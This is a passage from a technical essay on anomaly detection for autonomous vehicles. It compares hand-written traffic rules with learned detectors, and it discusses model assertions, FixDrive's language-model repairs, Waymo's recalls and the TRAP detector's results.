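Two junctions also count as independent evidence only if nothing else links them. If the car's camera tends to miss short yellow phases, it will report the same pattern all over town, and each new junction will add little or no evidence. Lights can also share a fault, for instance if one contractor miswires every light in a district. If that reduced the factor from 500 to 20, two junctions would give odds of only 4 to 1.

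When the odds are that close, it makes sense to ask a person. The city's traffic department could tell the car's operator whether traffic lights there normally skip yellow, and the answer would apply to every junction in the city.

Evidence that a traffic-light pattern is a convention is also strong evidence that it is allowed, because the authorities install the lights. A convention among drivers, however, can still be illegal. Drivers in a town may roll through stop signs at every junction, and two thousand independent sightings would show only that the practice is common.

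### Finding the condition for an exception

The rule against passing a red light needs an exception for the ambulance. If the program adds the rule "vehicles may pass a red light", the original ban no longer has any effect. Adding "unless the vehicle is an emergency vehicle with its warning lights on" to the ban keeps it in force for all other vehicles.

Writing such an exception is harder than counting, because the program must identify what the acceptable cases have in common. Suppose a log contains 12 vehicles that passed a red light, nine of them with flashing blue lights. A program that only counts would record 12 repeats of the same event. One that also compares the vehicles could propose flashing lights as the condition and leave the other three as violations. But if all nine were also white vans, "unless the vehicle is a white van" would fit the log equally well. Someone who knows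 why ambulances may pass red lights would reject that version, but the log alone can't be used to choose between them.

The exception must also specify whose behaviour it covers. It should stop the monitor from flagging an ambulance that passes a red light, but it must not allow the car's own planner to pass one. In the cone experiment, "exception" meant only that the program ignored an isolated error. The program did not add a condition to any rule, so the experiment did not test this kind of updating.

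### Fixed rules that choose what people label

A rule violation can also prompt an update to the network that the rule checks, rather than to the rule itself. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. A model assertion is a short program that examines a network's inputs and outputs and scores how serious an apparent error is, with 0 meaning that it found no error. One assertion checks whether the objects found by lidar overlap with those found by the camera. Another checks whether a car disappears from a video for one frame and then returns.

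The tested assertions took at most 60 lines of code each and had a precision of 88% to 100%, a figure that doesn't account for errors no assertion covers. They often caught errors that the network had made with high confidence, which active learning tends to miss because it usually selects cases where the network is uncertain.

Labelling every flagged image would cost too much, so Kang and colleagues wrote an algorithm to choose among them:

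1. In the first round, it picks flagged images at random across all the assertions. People label them, and the network trains on the labels.
2. It then measures how much less often each assertion is triggered.
3. In the next round, it favours the assertions with the largest reductions, and within each one it favours the more severe errors.
4. If no assertion has improved by at least 1%, it falls back on a standard selection method.

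For example, suppose that after one round the number of flickering cars has dropped by 20% and the number of disagreements between lidar and camera by 5%, while the number of impossible overlaps between vehicles has not changed. By this formula alone, about 80% of the next labels would go to flickering, 20% to the sensor disagreements, and none to the overlaps. That is efficient if more labels wouldn't help with overlaps, but the error that is hardest to fix may also be the most dangerous, so a carmaker would probably want to reserve some labels for it.

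The method cut labelling costs by up to 40% compared with choosing images by uncertainty. It is active learning in the strict sense, because the algorithm chooses the cases and people label them.

Kang and colleagues also tried training networks without human labelers. When a car vanished for one frame, the program filled in the missing box from the frames before and after, and the network trained on the corrected version. Training on these automatic labels improved the networks' scores by up to 46% in relative terms. However, the labels can be wrong if the assertion is wrong. If a cyclist is visible for just one frame between two parked vans, training with an assertion that rejects such brief appearances would teach the network to ignore the cyclist.

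When a violation recurs, the cone program changes the rule so that the alarm stops, while Kang and colleagues use their assertions to change the network so that it makes fewer errors. Changing the network is safer when the rule is right, but it can't correct a bad rule. People still have to write and revise the assertions.

### Language models that repair how a car drives

Another option is to keep the traffic rule and change the car's driving. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *FixDrive*, used a language model to write new instructions for Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Their system needs only one recorded violation and works in four steps:

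1. It calculates how far the car was from breaking the rule at each moment, using the robustness scores of signal temporal logic. It then selects the moment of the violation and an earlier "near miss", when the score first fell to 15 or below.
2. It sends the model an image of each moment, together with the rule, the weather and Apollo's current settings. The model was GPT-4 Turbo.
3. The model proposes instructions in a simple rule language. Each has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional end point. For example, when the car enters a junction on green with an obstacle within 20 m, it should keep to 30 km/h until it leaves.
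4. The system checks the format and replays the scenario in a simulator with the new instructions.

The researchers tested it on eight scenarios in which Apollo regularly broke a rule, and had the model propose 20 repairs for each. They compared the results with REDriver, an earlier system that corrects the car's planned path while it is driving:

| What went wrong | Apollo: runs without a violation | REDriver: runs without a violation | FixDrive: proposed repairs that worked |
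|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to yield at a green light and crashed | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Turned left from a stop sign into oncoming traffic | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entered a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Exceeded 30 km/h in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mishandled a junction with a traffic jam | 0% | 0% | 50% |
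| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The last column counts proposals and the other two count runs, so they are not directly comparable. Sun and colleagues also report that FixDrive passed 100% of runs in every scenario. This figure covers only the repairs that had worked, but it shows that those repairs were reliable when they repeated the scenario.

The model did best when the repair was a simple limit, such as a lower speed in fog, and worst when the car had to get past a stationary vehicle. The simulator rejects bad proposals, so a low success rate mainly adds time. A repair takes up to 15 minutes and costs about 8 cents. If each attempt costs that much, a 15% success rate means about seven attempts on average, or a little over 50 cents.

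One published repair shows why success in the simulator is not enough. After the crash at the green light, the model wrote two instructions. The first increases several safety distances whenever the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 m. The crash happened at a junction, but the instruction's trigger is "always", so it also applies in a queue or a car park. The second makes the car stop 5 m short of a red light, which is unrelated to a crash on green. Replaying the crash can show that the two instructions together prevent it, but not that both are necessary or that they are harmless elsewhere.

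Repairs can also make the car worse at following another rule. After the repair for running a red light, the car's margin on the rule for green lights fell from 4.7 to 2.8. The margin is still positive, so the car broke no rule, but a few more such repairs might reduce it to zero. Sun and colleagues report that their repairs did not harm performance in normal scenarios.

The results also depended on setting the near-miss score to 15. The researchers tried seven values from 1 to 30, and only 15 led to a working repair in all eight scenarios. For the crash at the green light, none of the other six values worked. The researchers chose 15 using the same scenarios on which they reported results, so success on new scenarios may be lower. How close a score of 15 is to a violation also depends on the rule. With a speed limit of 60 km/h, it corresponds to driving at 45 km/h, which is not close to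 breaking the limit.

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and current models would probably need fewer attempts. FixDrive would still need written rules, though, because it starts from a violation and has nothing to repair when no rule covers a dangerous situation.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

An update to a fleet on public roads is harder to judge than one in a simulator. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped while it displays its stop signals. Waymo explained the cause to NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

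Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. Sometimes a car that had stopped for a school bus calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Stopping for school buses and not blocking priority vehicles are both sensible aims, but here stopping should have come first. The design was not new, but the problem appeared only after a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had not intended this update to change how the cars behaved around school buses.

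Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall in December, after the work was complete. The updated cars no longer prioritise avoiding an obstruction over staying stopped for a school bus. The filing describes this change in behaviour but not whether Waymo wrote a rule, retrained a network or did both.

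The violations continued. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that five of the first 19 violations in Austin came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the school district that it had updated the software. A 20th citation followed on 1 December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A news report in the files of the Oregon Legislature dates the district's complaint about the five later violations to 20 November, which allows a rough split:

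| Period | Violations counted in Austin |
|---|---|
| Start of the school year to 5 November | 14 |
| 5 to 20 November, mostly while Waymo was installing the update | 5 |
| 20 November to mid-January, with the update on every car | 5 |

The five cases in the middle row are weak evidence against the update, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. The last five cases are stronger evidence that the problem persisted. We can't tell from the counts whether the rate fell, because we don't know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period, and the last period included the winter holidays.

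The last period also includes a violation with a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no one inside stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

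Here the software asked a person about a doubtful case, much as in active learning, but it used the answer to decide what to do at that moment. The answer was wrong. If the system had also used it as a training label, it would have learned that a bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms is not an active school bus. Asking a second person, or rejecting a "No" while the car's cameras detect a stop arm, would reduce this risk.

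Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. A program that learned from repetition would have counted those four as evidence that passing was normal.

The January case also shows why a log should group violations by cause as well as by outcome. The label "Passed a stopped school bus" covers both a car that drives on to avoid blocking the bus and a car that follows a wrong answer from a remote worker. Fully fixing the first fault would not fix the second. In its recall filing, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, whereas Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the additional violations may not have led to citations, but some may have had other causes.

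While engineers look for the cause, an operator can also restrict where or when its cars drive. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had done so or planned to. An operator can impose such a restriction before it knows the cause and lift it once the repair has been shown to work.

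In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. Most of the recorded incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

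## Why rules written in advance fail on unseen cases

The claim that purely rule-based methods often struggle with unseen cases comes from Bastola and colleagues, whose experiments do not test it. They compared their detector with seven others, none of them rule-based. They also used hand-written rules to decide which test trajectories were anomalous, so a program that applied the same rules to the same measurements would have scored 100%. The claim therefore rests on an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

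1. A rule responds only to conditions stated in a fixed vocabulary, such as "vehicle", "red light" or "gap below 50 m".
2. Roads keep producing things outside that vocabulary, and exceptions that nobody listed.
3. When no rule applies, the detector must treat the case as normal, which leads to misses, or as abnormal, which leads to false alarms.
4. Rules do not adjust themselves, so the same error recurs until somebody changes them.

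The first step is true by construction. If f(x) is the description of scene x in the detector's vocabulary and R is the rule set, then:

verdict(x) = R(f(x))

Two scenes with the same description get the same verdict, however many rules R contains. Gilpin and Kagal's monitor for driving plans covered all 24 combinations of traffic light, motion and pedestrian. But its vocabulary had no term for trees, so a road blocked by a fallen tree would have had the same description as an empty road. To distinguish the two, someone has to add a term to the vocabulary, and the car's perception system then has to supply the new facts.

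The other three steps are less secure, partly because "unseen case" covers several different situations.

### A hose, a load of traffic lights and a police officer

A case can be unseen because it contains a new object, combines familiar things in a new way, or calls for an exception to the usual rule. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) lists 112 scenarios in which a car might misjudge something outside its usual setting. Of these, 42 are derived from documented incidents, and the other 70 are invented cases that extend the same patterns to other objects and places.

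One of their scenarios is a charged fire hose (one full of pressurized water) lying across an open lane. Driving over it may damage the hose or interrupt the water supply, so the car should stop and wait until someone waves it through. Suppose the car's perception has no category for hoses and reports a flat strip of debris 7 cm high. *AUTO-DISCERN* has a rule for changing lanes when the car cannot drive over an obstacle, but a car with 15 cm of ground clearance can drive over this one. Its speed is legal and no other vehicle is close, so the car satisfies every rule and crosses the hose.

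Although the hose is new to the detector, California's vehicle code already forbids driving over a fire department's hose unless something protects it. Adding that rule would take one line, but it would work only if the perception network could tell a fire hose from a cable or a strip of tar.

Another scenario is a lorry that carries traffic lights as cargo. Here the car may identify every object correctly and still go wrong. American handbooks commonly tell drivers to treat a traffic light that is out of order as a stop sign, so a car behind the lorry might brake on a motorway for lights that control nothing. Gilpin's perception monitor might flag the scene, since a traffic light cannot move by itself, but it would blame the label. The label is right, and the mistake is to apply the stopping rule. Writing an exception looks easy until we try a few wordings:

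| Exception | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore signals that are moving | The lorry at speed | The same lorry in a traffic jam |
| Ignore signals attached to a vehicle | The lorry, moving or not | The stop arm of a school bus |
| Ignore signals that are not on the map | The lorry, moving or not | Temporary lights at roadworks |

The second wording is the most worrying, because somebody thinking about lorries could easily forget school buses.

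In the remaining example, a police officer waves cars through a red light. The car reads the light correctly, and the rule against entering on red is a good one, but drivers have to follow the officer. Traffic law provides for this. One rule that Ortiz and colleagues extracted from driving handbooks requires drivers to stop at a green light if an officer signals them to. Ohio's rule about driving on the right also has an exception for directions from an officer. A person infers from such rules that officers overrule signals in general, but a program that stored only these two would still have no rule allowing it to pass a red light.

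Without an exception for officers directing traffic, a monitor flags a car that correctly follows an officer's signal through a red light. Somebody can write a general exception, but most of the difficulty is then in determining when it applies. The car has to decide whether the person is an officer, whether the gesture means "go", and whether it is meant for this lane. If the exception triggers too easily, a pedestrian waving to a friend could send the car through a red light.

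Step 3 of the argument therefore fits only some unseen cases. No rule applies to the hose, but with the lorry and the officer a rule does apply and gives the wrong answer. A program that only looks for gaps in its rules would miss these cases.

What the car does also matters. Adejumo and colleagues label a scene and an action together as "normal" or "anomalous". Both scenes are strange, but stopping is normal at the hose and anomalous behind the lorry. A detector that flags strange scenes would flag both without identifying which response was wrong.

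### McCarthy, Lenat and Hart

The argument is much older than self-driving cars. In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy discussed what a program would need to know to cross a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However many conditions we list, someone can think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem, and the exceptions for the lorry are an example of it.

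McCarthy's remedy was to let a program assume that nothing is abnormal unless it has evidence to the contrary. Default rules work on the same principle. This assumption is sensible for planning a river crossing but a poor basis for an anomaly detector, which has to test that assumption.

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), McCarthy described a related weakness of MYCIN, a 1970s program that used several hundred rules to recommend treatment for bacterial infections. For a patient with cholera, it would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of diarrhoea first. MYCIN's rules were sound within their subject but didn't cover how long a patient can survive. Similarly, the car that crosses the hose has rules about obstacles that include nothing about firefighters.

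Douglas Lenat, who started the Cyc knowledge base in 1984, called such programs brittle, meaning that they work well within their subject but fail abruptly outside it. In one of his examples, a medical program is given a description of a rusty car and diagnoses measles, because nothing in the program flags the question as one it cannot answer. Lenat's solution was to add an enormous amount of everyday knowledge, so that a program could use general rules when it had no specialist rule that applied. This helps only if the program contains the relevant general knowledge and that knowledge is correct. A large store of facts can also produce a wrong answer where a small one would have produced none, as when Gilpin's monitor accepted a hamburger as a walking animal.

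The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reached a similar conclusion about laws. *The Concept of Law* (1961) discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers ordinary cars, but may or may not cover a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture. General words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and lawmakers cannot settle all the doubtful ones in advance because they cannot foresee them all or know what they would want in each. Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, had argued in 1958 that applying a rule can be doubtful even when the meaning of its words is clear. If veterans put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the ban was meant to cover it.

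As with the traffic lights on the lorry, the wording of the rule covers Fuller's truck but its purpose does not. Hart's point applies more to terms like "officer", "debris" and "closed lane", which a programmer may treat as settled once the perception system has a category for them. A judge can decide a doubtful case afterwards, but a car at 100 km/h covers 28 m every second and has to act before anyone can decide.

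### When no rule applies

Some rule-based systems in the literature use one of the defaults in step 3, and some use the other. A monitor built from traffic law passes anything that breaks no rule, while Gilpin's monitors flag an input as unreasonable if no rule supports it. Under one published rule, it is reasonable for an object to be moving if it is an animal. If that were the only rule about motion, a rolling suitcase would be flagged as unreasonable.

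We can put rough numbers on the choice. Suppose that the rules cover all but one in 1,000 moments of driving, and that 1% of the uncovered moments are dangerous. In a million moments, 1,000 are uncovered and ten of those are dangerous. If the detector treats uncovered moments as normal, it misses ten dangers. If it treats them as abnormal, it catches all ten and raises 990 false alarms. With q for the share of uncovered moments that are dangerous, flagging them is worthwhile when:

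cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (1 − q) / q

Here the ratio must exceed 99. It probably does if an alarm only saves a clip for engineers, but that is less clear if the alarm triggers hard braking. The right default also depends on q, which nobody knows for unforeseen cases.

However, a detector can also report that no rule applies, instead of labelling a case "normal" or "abnormal". The car can then slow down, ask a remote worker or consult another detector. This weakens step 3 considerably, but each response has drawbacks. A remote worker gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin in January 2026. Stopping is not always safe either, whatever the reason for it. DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that, after a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo car blocked emergency crews until a deputy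 constable got in and drove it away.

Step 4, that rules do not adjust themselves, is true of a fixed rule set, but people can revise rules, and some programs can do so automatically. Either way, revision needs at least one recorded case to start from, and a miss often leaves no record unless somebody complains or something breaks. Most learned detectors also stay the same after training until a team retrains them. The comparison should therefore focus on how each kind of detector handles a case the first time it encounters it.

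### How many cases the rule writers left out

Step 2 is an empirical claim, and handbooks provide some evidence for it. In a second round of extraction with more keywords, Ortiz and colleagues obtained 709 rules and had to repair about three quarters of them by hand. Only nine of the rules concern emergency vehicles. Eleven concern wildlife, most of them from Florida, and only Arizona's handbook has a warning about dust storms. The researchers conclude that no handbook considers every situation. Automatic extraction can also make a rule too broad. According to one handbook sentence, drivers who are already in an intersection when they see an emergency vehicle should continue through the intersection. The program left out the emergency vehicle, so the extracted rule applied to any car in an intersection, and the researchers had to restore the condition by hand.

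Combining the handbooks would close some of these gaps. But handbooks are written for people, so they leave out what people already know, such as that drivers should ignore traffic lights being carried on the back of a lorry.

Rule writers can look for such omissions systematically. Adejumo and colleagues take an object that normally demands a response, move it or a look-alike to an unusual setting, and write down the right and wrong reactions. They began with 12 scenarios and added another 100, in categories that include reflections, unusual cargo and emergency scenes. The approach suits new combinations of familiar objects and settings, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Forty kinds of object in 25 settings give 1,000 pairs, which a team could review by hand. If 20 kinds of weather and lighting also matter, there are 20,000 combinations. The approach also can't produce an object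 that is missing from the original list of objects.

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers usually call hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified "unknown unsafe". Nobody can write a rule that names one of these scenarios until testing or an accident exposes it, at which point it becomes "known unsafe". Developers are expected to make the unknown group as small as they reasonably can, but they cannot inspect what remains in it.

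They can estimate how often it will surprise them. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

P(next anomaly is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ / N

N is the number of anomalies in the log, and n₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it only once. If a log of 2,000 anomalies contains 60 such kinds, about 3% of future anomalies will be new. A fleet that logs 100 anomalies a day should see about three new kinds daily at first. The result depends on how finely engineers divide anomalies into kinds, and it ignores anomalies nobody noticed. It also assumes that future roads resemble current ones, which is false when a company starts operating in another city. Still, it would let a developer measure the "often" in the original claim.

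### Fireworks, floods and closed freeways in 2026

Robotaxi incidents are useful for checking which kinds of surprise occur in practice and whether a written rule could have covered them. Waymo's driving software is largely learned, so its incidents do not show that a rule-based detector failed.

The clearest example of something new in the road comes from San Francisco, where at least two Waymo cars drove through lit fireworks on 4 July 2026. One was empty and caught fire. According to *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026), a passenger in the other filmed it driving through a firework that was exploding in the middle of an intersection. Fireworks on the road are rare on most days but predictable on 4 July, so someone could have written a rule for them beforehand.

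Flooding is even less of a surprise. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into water on a flooded road, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The speed limit was 40 mph and the car had slowed down first, according to KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which, on faster roads, a car may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The software could thus detect the hazard and still respond too weakly, so a detector that only added the label "anomaly" would have provided little new information.

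As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its operations and updated its maps. All affected vehicles had received these changes by 20 April, the day of the incident, according to NHTSA (2026). A weather limit is a blunt written rule that does not depend on recognising water, but it can keep cars off roads that turn out to be dry.

Errors in freeway construction zones proved harder to fix. Near Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, as The Washington Times (2026) reports from the company's filing. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June (NHTSA, 2026). Then, on 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press.

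There were at least 13 incursions in the spring and three in November, but they probably involved far fewer kinds of unseen case. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so one gap can produce five incidents in a day. Waymo called the events largely isolated, but Potter reports that California's motor vehicle department described them as recurrent and found that earlier fixes had not worked. Sixteen incursions may be few for the distance driven, but the problem returned after a recall, which supports the department's description.

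Cones and closure signs are common, and drivers know not to enter a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the spring incidents to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Neither cause is a missing rule. A rule against entering the zone could not have triggered in a car that did not recognise it. If the car recognised the zone but gave priority to avoiding another hazard, a separate rule that checked the planned path might have caught the error. The school-bus violations of 2025 also came from a conflict between two reasonable aims.

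The traffic break of 6 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco is the case most like that of the officer at the red light. A program that knows only the overtaking rules would treat patrol cars holding back traffic as slow vehicles with an empty road ahead, which it would normally be sensible to pass. But the slow driving was an instruction, and an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo car to slow it down.

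Fire scenes have caused trouble for longer. Adejumo and colleagues base some of their scenarios on reports from December 2023 that driverless cars in San Francisco had repeatedly interfered with fire crews, so fire scenes were a known hazard by 2026. Of all these incidents, only the one involving fireworks comes close to something that rule writers might reasonably have missed. The others mostly involved known hazards in an arrangement that the car misread or gave too little priority. Under ISO 21448, these were known unsafe, at least as broad categories.

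### Rules that do not name the danger

The best reply to the argument is that a rule can cover a hazard without naming it. Arizona's rule about dust storms names the cause, but California's handbook has a more general rule that driving faster than 30 mph is unsafe if you cannot see farther than 100 feet. This covers dust, fog, wildfire smoke and anything else that blocks the view, including causes its writers did not foresee.

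The numbers in the California rule are reasonable too. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a driver with a one-second reaction time who brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 28 m to stop, and 100 feet is 30 m. A program can apply the principle to any visibility. At 15 m, the same assumptions give a maximum speed of about 31 km/h.

Rules like this avoid much of step 2 because they describe what could happen to the car without naming the cause. Bastola and colleagues use the same idea when they train their learned detector to anticipate crashes and departures from the road. They reason that the worst outcomes are few, while anomalies can take a new form every time. Gilpin's threat rule also ignores labels, and Gilpin argues that a car should stop for a large object in the road even if it cannot identify the object. Regulators write requirements this way too. California wants proof that Waymo's cars can handle construction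 zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards before it reopens the freeways to them, and the last phrase covers hazards that the list doesn't name.

How much this buys depends on the rule. The table applies Gilpin's threat rule to the cases above, along with a broader rule that flags any surface ahead unless the sensors confirm that it is clear and solid:

| Case | Large, moving and near? | Surface not confirmed clear and solid? |
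|---|---|---|
| Unknown animal crossing the lane | Flagged | Flagged |
| Charged fire hose | Missed | Flagged if the sensors detect it |
| Standing floodwater | Missed | Flagged if the sensors detect the water |
| Lit firework on the road | Missed, because it is small | Probably flagged |
| Lane closed by cones | Missed | Flagged at the cones, but not in the empty lane behind them |
| Patrol car holding back traffic | Flagged, like every other vehicle nearby | Missed |

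The threat rule covers the animal whatever its species, which is an advantage over a list of animals, but it misses most of the other cases. The broader rule does better with physical hazards, but neither rule deals properly with the closed lane or the traffic break. The road behind the cones may be clear and solid. It is off limits by convention, and a rule about physical danger does not include that convention. Such a rule also falls short with the hose, since driving over it harms the fire crew and may leave the car undamaged. Driving over the hose would not count as one of Bastola and colleagues' worst outcomes, and neither would passing a stopped school bus.

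Broad rules also cause false alarms. Suppose a car meets 2,000 harmless puddles for every flood it cannot cross, and its sensors detect 95% of those floods but misclassify 1% of puddles as floods. The car will stop for 20 puddles for each flood it meets, and fewer than one stop in 20 will be justified. Even if it misclassifies only one puddle in 1,000, about two thirds of its stops will be unnecessary. Slowing down instead of stopping would make each false alarm less disruptive, but the car in San Antonio slowed down and still ended up in the water.

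Gilpin gives plastic bags as another example. A car should ignore a bag blowing across the road, but not every small object, because nails and potholes can burst a tyre. A size limit cannot separate these cases. Adding an exception for bags makes the rule depend on recognising bags, so it is no longer independent of the list of known objects.

A rule that does not use labels still requires measurements. The threat rule requires an object's size, distance and motion, but in the 2018 Uber crash the software kept losing track of the motion whenever the label changed. Flood depth is even harder to measure because the surface of the water may look much the same at 5 cm as at 50 cm, and a rule about depth cannot help if the car cannot measure it.

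The rule may never receive the object. Gilpin wrote in 2020 that many manufacturers had their cars ignore objects detected with low confidence, because constant stopping and starting made passengers uncomfortable. Such a filter sits between perception and the rules. A network is often less confident about things it has never encountered, so the filter can remove the objects that the abstract rule was meant to catch.

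## Whether learned detectors and language models handle unseen cases better

The gaps in written rules are a reason to prefer another method only if that method can close them. A learned detector can flag driving that looks wrong without a rule that describes the fault, and a language model may have learned from its training text that a traffic light carried on a lorry doesn't control traffic. Researchers have tested both ideas, but they have mostly compared these methods with other learned detectors and rarely with rules.

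### How TRAP learns to expect a crash

Bastola and colleagues call their detector TRAP, short for Trajectory-Reward Guided Adaptive Pretraining. It runs on data from a simulated car with 240 lidar beams and 24 sensors for lane lines and road edges. Training has four steps:

1. *Learn a reward.* The researchers take a competent driving program and add varying amounts of noise to its actions. More noise means worse driving, so they can rank the drives without human judges. A network then learns to score each moment so that better drives get higher totals. Learning a reward from examples in this way is known as inverse reinforcement learning.
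2. *Label the disasters.* A drive gets the label 1 if it ends in a crash or off the road, and 0 otherwise.
3. *Shorten the drives.* The program cuts a random length off the end of each drive. It also makes several shorter copies of each drive that ended badly, and the copies keep the label 1.
4. *Train a classifier.* DistilBERT, a small language model adapted to take sensor readings, actions and rewards in place of words, learns to predict the label.

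In the first step, the network compares two drives A and B by their total rewards, R(A) and R(B):

P(B is better than A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the rewards total 2 for drive A and 3 for drive B, the network gives B a 73% chance of being the better drive. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the known ranking.

The third step produces early warnings. A copy may stop long before the crash but still have the label 1, so the classifier has to find signs of trouble in the remaining frames. But some copies can be as short as two frames and may show nothing wrong, so training on them probably teaches the classifier to flag some normal driving.

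### What the TRAP results measure

The researchers trained TRAP on 5,000 simulated trajectories and tested it on more than 14,000 others, after trimming the ends so that no crash was visible. They mainly compared TRAP with Isolation Forest, an older method that needs no labels. Isolation Forest splits the data at random until each trajectory is separated from the rest, and treats those that need few splits as anomalies. The researchers also trained an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, on the same crash labels as TRAP.

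| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Normal trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 23% |
| Isolation Forest | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 2% |
| LSTM | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 3% |
| Flagging everything | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 100% |

The last column, the last row and the recall of Isolation Forest were calculated from the published figures, which imply that about 44% of the test trajectories were anomalous. TRAP misses far fewer anomalies than Isolation Forest but flags about ten times as many normal trajectories. If only one trajectory in 10,000 were anomalous, about one TRAP flag in 2,600 would be correct, compared with one in 420 for Isolation Forest. TRAP's higher F1 therefore depends partly on the high share of anomalies in the test set.

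Learning a reward does not guarantee a good detector. An earlier method that also used inverse reinforcement learning classified only 27% of trajectories correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

When the researchers simulated sensor noise by randomly setting lidar readings to zero, TRAP's F1 rose to as much as 0.88 and Isolation Forest's to 0.87. They suggest that noise increases the contrast between normal and anomalous driving. But a detector that recognised tailgating from the gap ahead should get worse when it loses measurements of that gap, so the scores may depend on something else in the simulated data.

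A more basic problem is that the test labels came from hand-written rules, so a flag on any dangerous manoeuvre outside those rules counted as a false alarm. The test therefore didn't measure how well TRAP detects unseen anomalies. It also didn't compare TRAP with a rule-based detector. For a fair comparison, that detector would have had to use the same lidar and lane sensors as TRAP, rather than the exact speeds and headings that the labelling rules took from the simulator.

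### Removing anomaly types from training

Bastola and colleagues also removed some of the five anomaly types from the training data and tested the detectors again:

| Types removed from training | F1 of TRAP | F1 of Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Two most common | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Three most common | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Three least common | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Two least common | 0.73 | 0.69 |

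Most of these scores rose when the detector had not seen that type of anomaly in training. This is probably because Isolation Forest treats whatever is common in its training data as normal. If sudden braking is frequent there, the detector classifies it as normal, and removing those examples makes later cases easier to detect. TRAP may benefit similarly, because an anomalous drive that does not end in a crash gets the same label as a normal one.

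This is encouraging, but the published scores cover the whole test set, so they don't show how many anomalies of the removed types each detector caught. TRAP's lead over Isolation Forest also shrank from 0.13 with nothing removed to between 0.02 and 0.04 in three of the four tests, and disappeared in the other.

### Detectors trained on ordinary driving

Ji and colleagues ran a cleaner test of unseen accidents by training their detector, Xen, only on the uneventful parts of dashcam videos, so every accident in the test was new to it. One part of Xen predicts the next image, another models how pairs of road users normally move relative to each other, and a third predicts each road user's path. Poor predictions raise the anomaly score. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements over time, merges the results.

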